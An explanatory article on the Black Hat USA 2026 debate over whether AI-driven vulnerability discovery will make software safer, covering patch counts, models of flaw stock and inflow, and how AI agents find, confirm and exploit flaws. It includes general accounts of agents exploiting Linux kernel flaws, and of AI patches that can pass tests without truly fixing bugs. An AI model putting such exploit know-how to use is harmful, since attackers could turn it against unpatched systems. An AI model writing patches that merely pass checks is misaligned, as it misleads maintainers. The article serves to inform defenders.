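# The Black Hat USA 2026 debate on whether AI-driven vulnerability discovery will make software safer

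## The question raised at Black Hat USA 2026

Black Hat USA is an annual computer security conference that began in 1997. Researchers present newly found weaknesses in software and hardware, companies sell products meant to guard against them, and government officials explain their policies. The 2026 event ran from 1 to 6 August at the Mandalay Bay convention centre in Las Vegas. Its organiser, Black Hat, had announced a programme of more than 100 peer-reviewed talks. Training courses filled the first four days. The talks, tool demonstrations and exhibition hall followed on 5 and 6 August, according to Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026). Montenegro and Ashley's *A Loud Floor and a Quiet Gap* (2026) reports that more than 23,000 people attended, over 15% more than the year before.

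At Black Hat USA 2026, the reporter Eric Geller found it hard to overhear a conversation about anything other than artificial intelligence, and he found few people with clear answers (Geller (2026), in *How AI anxieties dominated the summer’s big cybersecurity conference*). People were talking about AI because, a few months earlier, flaw reports produced with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, had become more reliable. Such a report was quite likely to be worthless in 2025 but usually pointed to a real bug by 2026, according to Josh Aas in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), published in July by the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service. Aas asked whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead and whether anyone could keep software secure enough, and he wrote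 that "nobody knows how it'll all play out".

WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, published the plainest version of the question in an August article titled *Will vulnerability discovery decline in the AI era?* The article is written in the first person, probably by Tony Anscombe, ESET's chief security evangelist and the presenter of the site's *This month in security with Tony Anscombe* (2026). Anscombe signed the site's companion report on the conference, dated 12 August.

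The disagreement ran through separate keynotes, panels and write-ups rather than a staged debate, and most of the people involved did not answer one another. On 5 August, David Weston of Microsoft told the audience that serious flaws were ceasing to be rare and that defenders should put prevention first, according to IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026). American and British officials spoke on a panel the same day. On 6 August, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University gave the keynote that the ESET article discusses, and analysts published their verdicts over the following weeks. Many of these people were talking about different stages in the life of a flaw, so it helps to follow one flaw through all of them.

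### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose that in 2011 a programmer wrote a small library, a reusable piece of code, for reading calendar invitations. The code is open source, so anyone may read it and build on it, and several mail programs and a hospital's appointment system now include it. For fifteen years, nobody notices that one line of the library uses a number from the invitation file, the length of the event's title, without checking it. If that number is false, the library copies more data than it has set aside memory for and overwrites the adjacent memory.

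A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make the software do what its owner does not allow. The line is a vulnerability from the day the programmer writes it, even if nobody knows about it. It therefore counts towards the stock of flaws, meaning all the vulnerabilities present in software at a given time.

In March 2026 a researcher runs an AI system over the library, and the system flags the line. She builds a harmless test invitation, watches the program crash, and concludes that the flaw is real. She writes privately to the maintainer, who reviews and releases changes to the library, unpaid, in the evenings. They agree that she will publish nothing for ninety days unless a fix comes out sooner. This arrangement is called coordinated disclosure, and it means that the finder tells the maintainer first and the public only after a fix or an agreed delay. The flaw is a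 zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists when someone finds or uses it. It is also now part of the backlog of vulnerabilities that people have found but not yet fixed.

The maintainer reproduces the crash and writes a patch, a change to the software that repairs the vulnerability. This one is a few lines of code that compare the stated length with the memory available. He checks that ordinary invitations still open, which takes longer than writing the patch. The flaw receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In May he releases the new version and the researcher publishes her account.

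The library has been fixed, but the hospital is still running the vulnerable version. The company behind the appointment system has to add the new version of the library, test it and ship an update. Hospital staff then have to install that update, which may mean stopping the system late on a Sunday. Meanwhile, anyone can read the public account and try to write an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. The flaw stopped being a zero-day in May, yet the hospital is arguably in more danger in June than it was in February because many more people know about the flaw. The hospital remains vulnerable until it installs the update in August.

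If a criminal had found the same line in 2019 and kept quiet, he could have exploited it for years with no report to the maintainer and no CVE.

### Why discoveries might rise and then fall

The ESET article opens by noting that Microsoft's monthly patch counts had jumped over the summer, that the Arizona State team had found flaws faster than it could write them up, and that the US government had set up a clearing house named Gold Eagle to coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The author then tries what he calls an optimistic mindset and reasons from there.

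Finding vulnerabilities by hand takes a lot of skilled time, he argues, so discoveries used to arrive steadily, in numbers that grew each year. He attributes the growth to more researchers, more software and more money from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. At that pace, people could never have worked through the past thirty years of code, but he writes that AI search might "reach the end of the catalogue at some stage". After that, only improved models would find new vulnerabilities.

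For new software, the author expects any development team to run the same AI over its own code before release, so that flaws are removed before they reach users. As the models improve, he sees a prospect of virtually flaw-free software. Discoveries would peak as AI finds the flaws in older software, then decline, leading to what he calls "a meadow of peace and calm".

Some invented numbers make this argument easier to check. Suppose software contains 10,000 undiscovered flaws, human researchers find 2% of them each month, and new code adds 200 a month. Researchers then find flaws as fast as new code adds them, so the number of undiscovered flaws stays at 10,000. If AI raises the share found each month from 2% to 20%, researchers find 2,000 flaws in the first month, 1,640 in the second and 1,352 in the third. A year later they find about 320 a month, and eventually the figure settles at 200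 again. By then, the number of undiscovered flaws has fallen from 10,000 to 1,000.

So the peak and the decline do follow, and the gain is large. But the monthly count ends up exactly where it began, because in the long run searchers can only find the vulnerabilities that programmers add. New discoveries will become rare only if new and changed code adds far fewer than 200 vulnerabilities a month. If AI coding tools doubled the 200, discoveries would settle at 400 a month, however thoroughly anyone had searched the old code. The ESET argument therefore depends much more on its claim about new software than on its claim about old software, although the author gives old software more attention.

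The arithmetic also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it treats every flaw as equally easy to find. The author notes that AI is still in a learning phase and that the Arizona team found more flaws by adjusting its models and the way they worked. Later tools may therefore find flaws after current ones have stopped finding any. The argument also assumes, generously, that "any development team" has the tools. Montenegro and Ashley, analysts at the research firm Futurum, point out that during the spring Anthropic restricted its most capable vulnerability-finding models to a short list of large partners and providers of critical infrastructure. Among the practitioners they met in Las Vegas, they saw a similar split between well-funded organisations, which kept improving, and the rest, which struggled even to keep track of what software they run.

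The author's own doubts concern repair. Many security teams already struggled to patch running systems on time, and he thinks growth on this scale could overwhelm them. A team that cannot keep up can either leave software unpatched, which gives criminals more openings, or install patches without testing them, which will make some systems malfunction. In the invented case, the hospital could close the hole in May by installing the update untested, then find on Monday morning that nobody can book an appointment. He ends the article by acknowledging that the whole forecast may be "just a dream, or my misplaced optimism".

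### A lasting flood or a cleared backlog

The officials on the 5 August panel were less optimistic about this same period. Michael Duffy, the acting chief information security officer of the US federal government, said that more vulnerabilities were waiting to be fixed than ever before. Jonathon Ellison, director of national resilience at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, expected AI tools to greatly improve threat detection, but with "a really, really rocky road on the way". Both men were describing the next several years, according to Miller (2026), in *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*.

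Duffy's remark deserves more weight as evidence than Ellison's "rocky" forecast because Duffy was reporting a backlog that already existed. Ellison blamed the backlog on years of "underinvestment" in cybersecurity. If he is right, AI is largely finding problems left by past neglect, which people can in principle fix. On that point, Ellison is closer to the ESET author than the tone of his warning suggests.

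The meadow and the rocky road are compatible. Suppose that, in the earlier example with invented numbers, repairers can fix 500 flaws a month, two and a half times what they needed to fix before AI arrived. New discoveries start to fall in the second month, but the backlog of reported but unfixed flaws keeps growing until the ninth, when it reaches about 5,100. The repairers need two and a half years in all to clear it. Someone watching the discovery count would think the crisis was over long before the repairers had caught up. If they could fix only 200 flaws a month, they would never clear the backlog.

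Another official seemed to assume that not every flaw would be fixed. Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called for "ruthless prioritization" on a panel in the conference's opening session. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), the ESET companion piece, quotes the phrase with approval. The advice makes sense if many known flaws will stay open for a long time and defenders must choose which ones.

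Forrester, a research and advisory firm that sent analysts to the event, put the alternatives most clearly. Either the industry is heading for a "vulnpocalypse", an unending stream of vulnerabilities, or it is clearing a backlog of flaws that AI can now find easily. (Forrester uses "backlog" to mean old flaws that had gone undiscovered in the code, a broader category than flaws that have been reported but not fixed.) Either future could begin with a month of 2,000 discoveries, so the surge of spring and summer 2026 cannot by itself show which one has begun. Telling them apart would require tracking how the rate of discovery changes later, along with evidence about how many flaws new code contains.

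The Forrester analysts took neither side, arguing that in either case more findings and more machine-written patches do not make anyone safer, because an organisation still has to know which flaws matter, what to fix and whether the fix worked. They noticed that many exhibitors were selling help with what to fix, while products that check whether a fix had worked turned up more often in the booths of start-ups. In late August, after the conference, the blurb for S&P Global's podcast *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026) still included fears that a cascade of disclosures would overwhelm the ability to fix the flaws.

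### What the hopeful conclusion needs

The title of the ESET article is about discovery, and its subtitle is about whether tomorrow's software will be safer. Those are separate claims. If the old stock can run out and new code is cleaner, discoveries will fall. That would not help the hospital with the outdated appointment system, which also needs a maintainer with time to write a patch, a supplier that ships it, and enough luck or speed to install it before someone attacks. To get from the surge of 2026 to safer software, all of the following have to be at least roughly true:

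1. A fall in disclosures would reflect fewer flaws and less harm, and would not simply mean that people were reporting less.
2. AI systems find real vulnerabilities, of the kinds that attackers use, across most of the software that people depend on.
3. Searchers can run down the stock of old flaws faster than better models reveal further ones in the same code.
4. New and changed code brings in fewer vulnerabilities than before, even if AI lets developers write far more of it.
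5. Maintainers can check reports and release patches about as fast as the reports arrive, and the patches work.
6. Updates reach the machines that need them before attackers have a working exploit.
7. Defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, including defenders with small budgets and no security team.

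## Disclosures, flaws and harm as different measures

People who call software safer may mean that researchers are disclosing fewer security flaws, that the software contains fewer of them, or that attackers are doing less harm. The first premise on the list is that a fall in disclosures would reflect fewer flaws and less harm.

In the calendar library, the number of disclosures and the number of flaws can move in opposite directions. Suppose its maintainer spends a month running an AI system over the code and publishes forty fixes. Forty new CVEs appear, and the library has forty fewer flaws. If he then burns out and stops answering email, disclosures drop to zero while other contributors go on adding features, some of them with flaws. The number of flaws grows, even though the public record looks better than it has in years.

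Harm can move in the opposite direction from either measure. When the maintainer released his patch in May, the library had one fewer flaw, but the hospital, which was still running the old version, was in more danger. If the hospital installed a new booking module that added thirty flaws, and took the whole system off the public internet the same week, its software would have more flaws but a break-in would be less likely.

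Some disclosures have little bearing on harm. According to Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, AI tools are reporting bugs in parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that probably nobody uses any more, such as drivers for vintage hardware. Fixing one of these bugs removes a flaw but protects almost nobody. The kernel's networking developers were considering deleting old code of this kind, which would also remove undiscovered flaws without anyone disclosing them.

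Disclosures are the easiest of the three to count, which is probably why they make the headlines. Nobody can count flaws that haven't been found. Harm is also hard to measure, and even counts of exploited flaws show conflicting trends. Microsoft marked 21 of its own flaws as exploited in the first eleven months of 2026, down from 23 a year earlier, according to KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026). KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) puts additions to CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities at 324, up from 224. Google reported almost 100% more exploitation, according to Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

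### The counts up to November 2026

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. WeLiveSecurity gives 169 CVEs for April 2026, 118 for May, 571 for June and 622 for July. On those figures, the count rose almost fivefold in June and about 9% in July.

The jump in June mostly reflects what was included in the total. WeLiveSecurity notes that only 208 of the 571 were "direct Microsoft CVEs". The rest appear to be browser flaws. Microsoft builds its Edge browser on Chromium, an open-source browser project led by Google, so a flaw in Chromium is usually a flaw in Edge as well. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 200 Microsoft vulnerabilities in the June release and, separately, 360 browser vulnerabilities that Microsoft had patched so far that month. Microsoft stopped listing the Chromium ones individually in its update guide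 because there were so many. Microsoft's own release note, *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026), counts 219 Microsoft CVEs.

A series that counts the same thing every month is more useful. On 30 November, KBY Technologies, an IT firm, went through all of Microsoft's published data and counted each flaw once, in the month Microsoft first published it. It left out flaws in Chromium, Linux and other outside code. The count rose modestly in June and tripled in July.

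The table compares the firm's monthly figures with the totals reported for each Patch Tuesday. The release totals up to July come from WeLiveSecurity. August's 421 comes from a headline on the news site ISSSource, which also covered the November release (gHale, 2026, *November’s Patch Tuesday Clears 64 Critical Vulnerabilities*). September's total comes from Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026), and the last two come from Otto's *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (2026).

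| Month of 2026 | Patch Tuesday release, as reported | Microsoft's own flaws, whole month | Microsoft's own flaws, same month of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 169 | 181 | 132 |
| May | 118 | 162 | 80 |
| June | 571 (208 of them Microsoft's own) | 220 | 72 |
| July | 622 | 662 | 137 |
| August | 421 | 457 | 116 |
| September | 973 | 998 | 94 |
| October | 1,413 | 1,475 | 180 |
| November | 1,094 | 1,115 | 71 |

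The monthly count reached its highest level so far in October, then fell 24% in November. This is weak evidence of a peak, because the count also fell 31% between July and August, then more than tripled by October.

The flaws that Microsoft rates as critical give a slightly stronger hint. KBY Technologies counted 132 of them in September, 94 in October and 80 in November, and the October drop came while the total number of flaws was still rising. But the November count was close to those for July (78) and August (84), and September may have been an unusual month. Microsoft's next release was due on 8 December.

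Dustin Childs reviews each security update release for the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers. In September he saw "no signs of slowing down" in AI-assisted discovery, CyberScoop reported. In *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), he wrote that the November release was at least not a new record.

Public figures for other companies show a jump, but they compare only two points a year apart, so they cannot show a peak. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, up from 309 in the same update a year earlier, and one Chrome update fixed 433, up from 11 a year earlier, according to *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Linux Magazine gives a longer series for the Linux kernel, taken from a slide by the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman. Developers were dealing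 with about 500 vulnerabilities per release from version 6.9 until version 7.0, when the number reached roughly 1,200. At version 7.2 it was nearly 2,000 and still rising.

The US National Vulnerability Database, which the government builds on the CVE catalogue, recorded 45,207 flaws across all software between January and 27 July, The Star reports. By 14 November, the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 CVEs for 2026, against 48,150 in all of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). If the two counts cover roughly the same entries, the pace rose from about 220 a day before 27 July to about 480 a day afterwards. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November.

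That was well beyond what forecasters had expected. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had forecast 66,000 CVEs for the whole year. *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a post by DefectDojo, which sells vulnerability management tools, reports that the catalogue passed that figure in September. The overall catalogue therefore shows no sign of a peak, although a running total could hide a dip of a few weeks.

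### Who gives a flaw its number

Several hundred organisations may add flaws to the CVE catalogue by assigning them numbers, each for its own area. Microsoft, Google and Oracle number the flaws in their own products, some security companies number flaws in other people's, and MITRE, the non-profit that operates the catalogue, numbers many of the rest. These organisations differ in how many flaws they number and how quickly, and a company that finds a flaw in its own product can often fix it without numbering it. This matters more now that companies search their own code with AI. The Star reports that Google's own staff and tools found 401 of the 433 flaws in the Chrome update.

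A few large publishers can therefore move the worldwide count. In November 2025, new CVEs were down 25% from November 2024. The cause was administrative, according to a summary of Gooding's *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*. A handful of big publishers, including MITRE and the Linux kernel project, had slowed down, and another, the security company Patchstack, was going through an internal migration. Jerry Gamblin, a specialist in CVE data, concluded that global totals are a fragile measure of risk. Anyone waiting for discoveries to peak could have mistaken the November drop for the start of the decline.

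The kernel project's practice has the opposite effect. Since February 2024 it has assigned its own CVE numbers, and it gives one to nearly every bug fix that could conceivably affect security, because almost any kernel bug might turn out to be exploitable and the person fixing it often cannot tell. A project that waited for proof of an attack would publish far fewer CVEs for the same code, so it is a mistake to compare the kernel's total with another product's. Comparisons between kernel versions are much less affected, because the practice was in place before version 6.9 came out. The rise from 500 to nearly 2,000 probably does reflect more searching. Linux Magazine interprets it the same way, stressing that people are finding more vulnerabilities in the kernel and that this does not mean it contains more.

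Shared code causes double counting. One Chromium flaw can appear in both Google's and Microsoft's totals. It can also disappear from Microsoft's total because the company has changed what it lists, as it did in June. Oracle's total of 1,449 may also count some flaws more than once, since a flaw in a component shared by several Oracle products can require a fix in each.

Even careful reporters differ on how many flaws Microsoft fixed in its November release. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1,093, Otto 1,094 and gHale 1,095. Muncaster's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026) gives a figure about 140 higher and calls it a record, while Otto reported that the number had dropped since October. The two headlines therefore suggest opposite trends in the monthly total.

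Comparisons with earlier years are also inconsistent. Otto wrote that November's release was the second monthly release in a row to exceed the annual total of every previous year. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable, quoted in Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), counted 1,261 CVEs for Microsoft in 2020. By that count, October's release exceeded every earlier year's total, but November's did not.

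The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the US vulnerability database, adds severity scores and lists of affected products to the CVE entries it receives. It could not keep up with the volume, so in April 2026 it narrowed this work to priorities such as known exploited vulnerabilities and software that the federal government uses. It still lists the other entries, so 45,207 is a fair count of what came in. But a count of only the entries that the institute has scored or matched to a product could fall even while disclosures are rising.

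Even a perfect count would add together flaws of very different importance. James Wilson, technology editor at the security podcast network Risky Business, argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (2026) that some bugs are much easier to exploit than others, and that defenders can't tell which from the number fixed in an update. Childs asked of Microsoft's November total, "does the exact number actually matter?" It probably doesn't matter to a hospital deciding what to install on Sunday night. A rough count is good enough for judging whether discoveries will decline, provided the same people count the same things in the same way every month. Of the figures here, KBY Technologies' series comes closest to meeting that condition, but it covers only one company.

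### Stock, inflow and the height of the peak

To interpret any future fall in disclosures, we can extend the earlier invented example, in which discoveries surged and then fell back to their old level. Suppose programmers add 800 flaws a year to a large body of software, searchers find 5% of the undiscovered flaws each year, and maintainers repair everything searchers find. If there are fewer than 16,000 undiscovered flaws, searchers find fewer than 800 a year and their number grows, while if there are more than 16,000, searchers find more than 800 and their number shrinks. The number of undiscovered flaws therefore settles at 16,000, with 800 disclosures a year.

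Now AI raises the share that searchers find from 5% to 40%.

| Year | Stock at the start of the year | Found and repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 16,000 | 800 |
| 1 | 16,000 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 10,400 | 4,160 |
| 3 | 7,040 | 2,816 |
| 4 | 5,024 | 2,010 |
| 5 | 3,814 | 1,526 |
| 10 | 2,141 | 856 |

At the start of the first year with AI, the software contains 16,000 flaws. Searchers find 6,400 of them, maintainers repair those, and programmers add 800 more, leaving 10,400 at the start of the second year. The gap between the number of flaws and its new equilibrium of 2,000 shrinks by 40% each year, and annual disclosures eventually return to about 800.

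If *I* new flaws enter the software each year and searchers find a share *r* of the existing stock, the stock settles at *I*/*r* and yearly disclosures settle at *I*. The long-run number of disclosures therefore doesn't depend on the search rate, which is why discoveries in the earlier example ended where they began. Provided maintainers fix what searchers find, better search affects only the height of the peak (here eight times the old rate, because the share found rises from 5% to 40%) and the number of flaws that remain afterwards.

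The disclosure count is therefore a poor guide to how much software has improved. If the inflow doubled, disclosures would settle at twice their pre-AI level, but the stock would settle at 4,000, a quarter of what it was. Someone following only the CVE totals would think software had become worse.

A sudden jump to 40% is also a simplification. Suppose the share rises to 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 40% from the third. Searchers then find 1,600 flaws in the first year, 3,040 in the second, 5,184 in the third and 3,430 in the fourth. Disclosures rise for three years even though the stock shrinks throughout. Microsoft's numbers could have risen from August to October for the same reason, with search improving faster than the stock ran down. They could equally well have risen while the stock hardly changed.

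A fall in disclosures is just as ambiguous. If funding for the search runs out after the first year of the sudden-jump example, and the share of flaws found drops from 40% to 10%, disclosures fall from 6,400 to 1,040. That decline is much steeper than the one in the table, yet 10,400 flaws are still in the code. An observer could distinguish it from real progress only by knowing how hard people were searching, which the monthly patch counts do not include.

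Repair matters even more. Suppose maintainers fix only half of what searchers find, and searchers never report the same flaw twice. The disclosure figures are the same as in the table, but the total stock of known and unknown flaws falls only to about 11,500 after four years and then climbs, soon by roughly 400 a year. It passes its starting level of 16,000 in the eighteenth year, although disclosures have by then settled back to about 800 a year.

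The first premise therefore holds only under certain conditions, which most of the other premises concern. Premises 2 and 3 concern how easily AI finds different kinds of flaws. The model uses one search rate for every flaw, but AI may be good at finding some kinds and miss others. Disclosures would then fall once the easy flaws were gone, and a better AI model would start a new peak. Premise 4 concerns the inflow of new flaws, which the model fixes at 800 a year. Premise 5 concerns repair, including whether the patches are sound. If one patch in ten introduced a new flaw, disclosures would settle at about 890 a year instead of 800.

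The model also removes a flaw from the stock as soon as a maintainer fixes it, though the hospital keeps running the old version until August. Premise 6 covers this delay. The model does not include harm. Two thousand remaining flaws could do more harm than sixteen thousand if attackers had become much better at finding and using them, so premise 7 has to compare what AI does for attackers and defenders.

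## How AI systems find vulnerabilities

The hopeful argument holds only if AI systems can find real vulnerabilities, of the kinds attackers use, across most of the software people depend on. How well they do this depends only partly on the language model, which by itself takes in text and returns text. To search a large program, researchers build a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, splits up its work and checks its results. Forrester's analysts came across harnesses everywhere at Black Hat USA 2026, including at a sponsored lunch session called "The Harness Wars". They thought that the smartest model had mattered most early in 2026 and that the best harness would matter most in the second half of the year. An experiment at Arizona State University gives this view some support, but a search that OpenAI published in November suggests the opposite.

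### The stages of a search

The calendar library from the earlier example is small enough for a model to read in one go, but the Linux kernel has millions of lines, so a search has to start by choosing which code to examine. OpenAI's system used "scout" agents to pick out the parts most worth auditing, according to Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps.) Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, used a much cruder method. He had the company's coding agent, Claude Code, go through the kernel one file at a time. AI Beat (2026) reports that this gave him several hundred candidate vulnerabilities.

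Next the model reads the chosen code for possible vulnerabilities. It looks for places where the programmer relied on an assumption that an outsider can violate, such as the unchecked title length in the calendar library. In OpenAI's system, "analyst" agents did this.

Many plausible suspicions are wrong. For example, another part of the library may reject overlong titles, so a false number never reaches the dangerous line. Because flaws are rare, even a careful model will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) and 100 of them contain a vulnerability. A model that flags 90% of the faulty functions and only 5% of the sound ones produces 90 correct reports and 4,995 wrong ones, so fewer than 2% of its reports are correct. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt gave a talk on this problem at Black Hat USA 2025, according to Conference Intel's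 *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*.

His remedy was to make the agent supply evidence that an ordinary program can check, instead of relying on how persuasive its explanation is. For the calendar library, the harness could start an isolated copy of the software, open the test invitation and see whether it crashes. For flaws that don't cause a crash, a tester can use a canary, a unique piece of text placed where no outsider should be able to read it. If the agent returns that text, it has found a way to read protected data.

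If a test of this kind confirms 80% of the real flaws in the invented example and lets through one in every thousand wrong reports, it leaves 72 real flaws and about five false alarms. It also discards 18 real flaws that the agent could not demonstrate, so a strict harness will report fewer flaws than the model flagged.

The harness then has to remove duplicate reports. Several agents may describe the same flaw in different words, and one faulty function that ten others use can look like ten flaws. The harness groups reports by cause and compares them with flaws that other people have already reported. Trail of Bits, a security company, has built AI-assisted workflows for removing duplicates, sorting reports and patching. Open-source projects including Python and the download tool cURL can run these workflows with support from OpenAI.

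The system then has to judge how severe each flaw is. The most convincing way is to have an agent try to write a working exploit on an isolated machine. Success proves that the flaw can be exploited, but a flaw that defeats one agent may still be dangerous, since a better agent might succeed. Models were very poor at this until the spring of 2026. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws the model had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits when the company repeated the experiment.

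Better severity tests can also change how serious people think old bugs are. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more serious than earlier reports had suggested, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

Finally, an agent drafts a patch, rebuilds the software and runs the test again. A patch that rejected every invitation would pass the test because the library would no longer crash, but the calendar would be useless. OpenAI's system therefore sends its candidate patches to people for review. Forrester reports that in research the security company 1Password presented at Black Hat, only 26% of AI-written patches fully removed the flaw without changing what the application was meant to do.

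### How this differs from fuzzing

Long before language models could read code, researchers automated the search for flaws with fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. If anyone had run one on the calendar library, it could well have found the flaw, because it would eventually have altered the number that gives the title's length. Fuzzers are cheap to run and raise few false alarms, because every report includes an input that caused a crash.

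But a fuzzer generates test files without using any information about what the code is for. Suppose the library processes an invitation only if the file contains one particular four-byte value. A random guess is right once in about 4.3 billion tries, which takes five days on average at 10,000 tries a second. If the file needs two such values at once, the expected wait is about 58 million years. A model can read the required values in the code and write them into its test file. Real fuzzers are much faster than random guessing, because they start from valid files and keep any altered file that reaches a new part of the program. But they have difficulty finding flaws that appear only after a particular series of events. They also miss flaws that cause no visible error, such as a booking page that shows one patient another patient's appointments, unless someone has programmed the fuzzer to check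 for them.

Carlini used a language model to find a Linux kernel flaw that had survived audits, automated code scans and fuzzing since March 2003, according to AI Beat. The flaw shows up only when two client computers interact with a file server in a certain way, which random input to a single program would probably never reproduce. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Carlini told a security conference, "I have never found one of these in my life before," referring to this class of remotely exploitable memory errors. He said that with language models he had a bunch.

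His search also shows how much a total depends on the stage being counted. When AI Beat wrote about the several hundred candidates in April, they had led to five confirmed patches. The AI was producing candidates faster than one person could verify them, according to The Slop, a news site.

The two methods can work together. An AI agent can write a fuzzer, run it and study the crashes. The test stage of an AI search also shares the fuzzer's main strength, because it runs the program to see what happens.

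### The Arizona State experiment

Yan Shoshitaishvili's keynote on 6 August was titled "Vulnerability Research in the Agentic Age", according to thenote.app's *Black Hat preview*. WeLiveSecurity reports that the talk centred on an experiment he ran with undergraduates at Arizona State University.

The team took its benchmark from a June 2026 Washington Post article that, according to Shoshitaishvili, credited Claude Mythos with finding 479 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The team had found around 300 using earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models. It attributed the difference to the workflows used with Mythos. A workflow is a fixed order of steps, such as the stages described above, and so is part of the harness. The team then built similar workflows around three GPT models and found around 600 vulnerabilities. The number rose to approximately 1,000 after the team "trained" the models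 using the properties of previously known vulnerabilities.

By then the team was finding flaws faster than it could report them with detailed research and proposed fixes. The team saw this as further reason to doubt the usual responsible disclosure process, which it already considered broken. In the same keynote, according to Forrester, Shoshitaishvili said that rewriting important C and C++ libraries in Rust, a memory-safe language, had not eliminated the bugs.

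The first step, from 300 to 600, is more informative because older models made it with better workflows. Finding 479 flaws therefore didn't require a newer model, and a good part of Mythos's apparent advantage may have come from how people used it. However, WeLiveSecurity mentions three GPT models at the second step without saying how many the team had used at the first, and three models may find more than one because they make different mistakes. The article also gives no costs or running times, so the team may have doubled its yield partly by searching for longer.

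The second step is harder to interpret because "trained" could mean two things. The students may have changed the models themselves by adjusting their internal numbers on examples of old flaws, which is what the word usually means in machine learning. Or they may have put descriptions of old flaws into the instructions, such as a note that calendar software often fails to check the length of a title. That would have improved the harness without changing the models. Either way, the method would tend to find more flaws of familiar kinds, but it may have done little to find kinds that nobody had described before.

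WeLiveSecurity also does not say what the team counted as a vulnerability. The 1,000 could be flaws that the students reproduced on a running kernel, or suspected flaws that a model checked again and did not reject. The team could not write up its findings fast enough, so kernel developers had probably not confirmed all of them. It is also unclear whether the 1,000 include the earlier 600, and how many of them Mythos had also found. If the totals are cumulative, using the properties of known flaws added about 400.

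WeLiveSecurity got the figure of 479 from a speaker, who had taken it from a newspaper. It covers only what Anthropic's search had produced by a certain date, and Anthropic may have searched a different version of the kernel or stopped early. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that workflows help than that the students' system had overtaken Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

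OpenAI gave a fuller account of its own search of the same code in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026. The company described a system that finds flaws, confirms them, tries to exploit them and writes patches without human help. The system used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra specialised for security work. OpenAI released the model to a select group of approved customers on 5 November and announced the release in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

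After the scouts and analysts finished, triage agents reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in isolated virtual machines, Leong reports. Other agents then tried to exploit them against the kernel's modern defences and succeeded with 948. Each of the 948 was a local privilege escalation, which lets someone who can already run programs on a machine as an ordinary user become its administrator, or "root" in Linux. At least ten of the exploitation techniques were previously unknown, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

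The system exploited 55% of the flaws it reproduced to gain administrator access. The other 776 are still bugs, and some may be dangerous in other ways, such as by letting a user crash the machine.

The run cost about $1.2 million in API fees for using the model. Kovacs (2026) calculates in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that this is roughly $1,280 for each of the 948. For each of the 1,724, it is about $700. Both averages include fees for code where the agents found nothing. They leave out the salaries of the people who built the system and the time kernel developers need to review the patches. Still, $1.2 million is modest for a large company or a government, considering how many servers and phones run Linux.

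A third of the 948 flaws "were being publicly discussed", according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. With so many people searching the kernel in 2026, some overlap is to be expected. Adding OpenAI's total to Arizona State's or Anthropic's would therefore count some flaws more than once.

OpenAI also ran an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same harness. Bot Mutiny reports that it exploited 166 flaws and that GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many. Because the harness stayed the same, this comparison tests the model's contribution much better than any comparison between two organisations' totals. However, it mixes two changes, since GPT-6 Cyber is from a newer generation and is also specialised for security. OpenAI had a security model in the older generation, GPT-5.6 Cyber, but this comparison doesn't use it.

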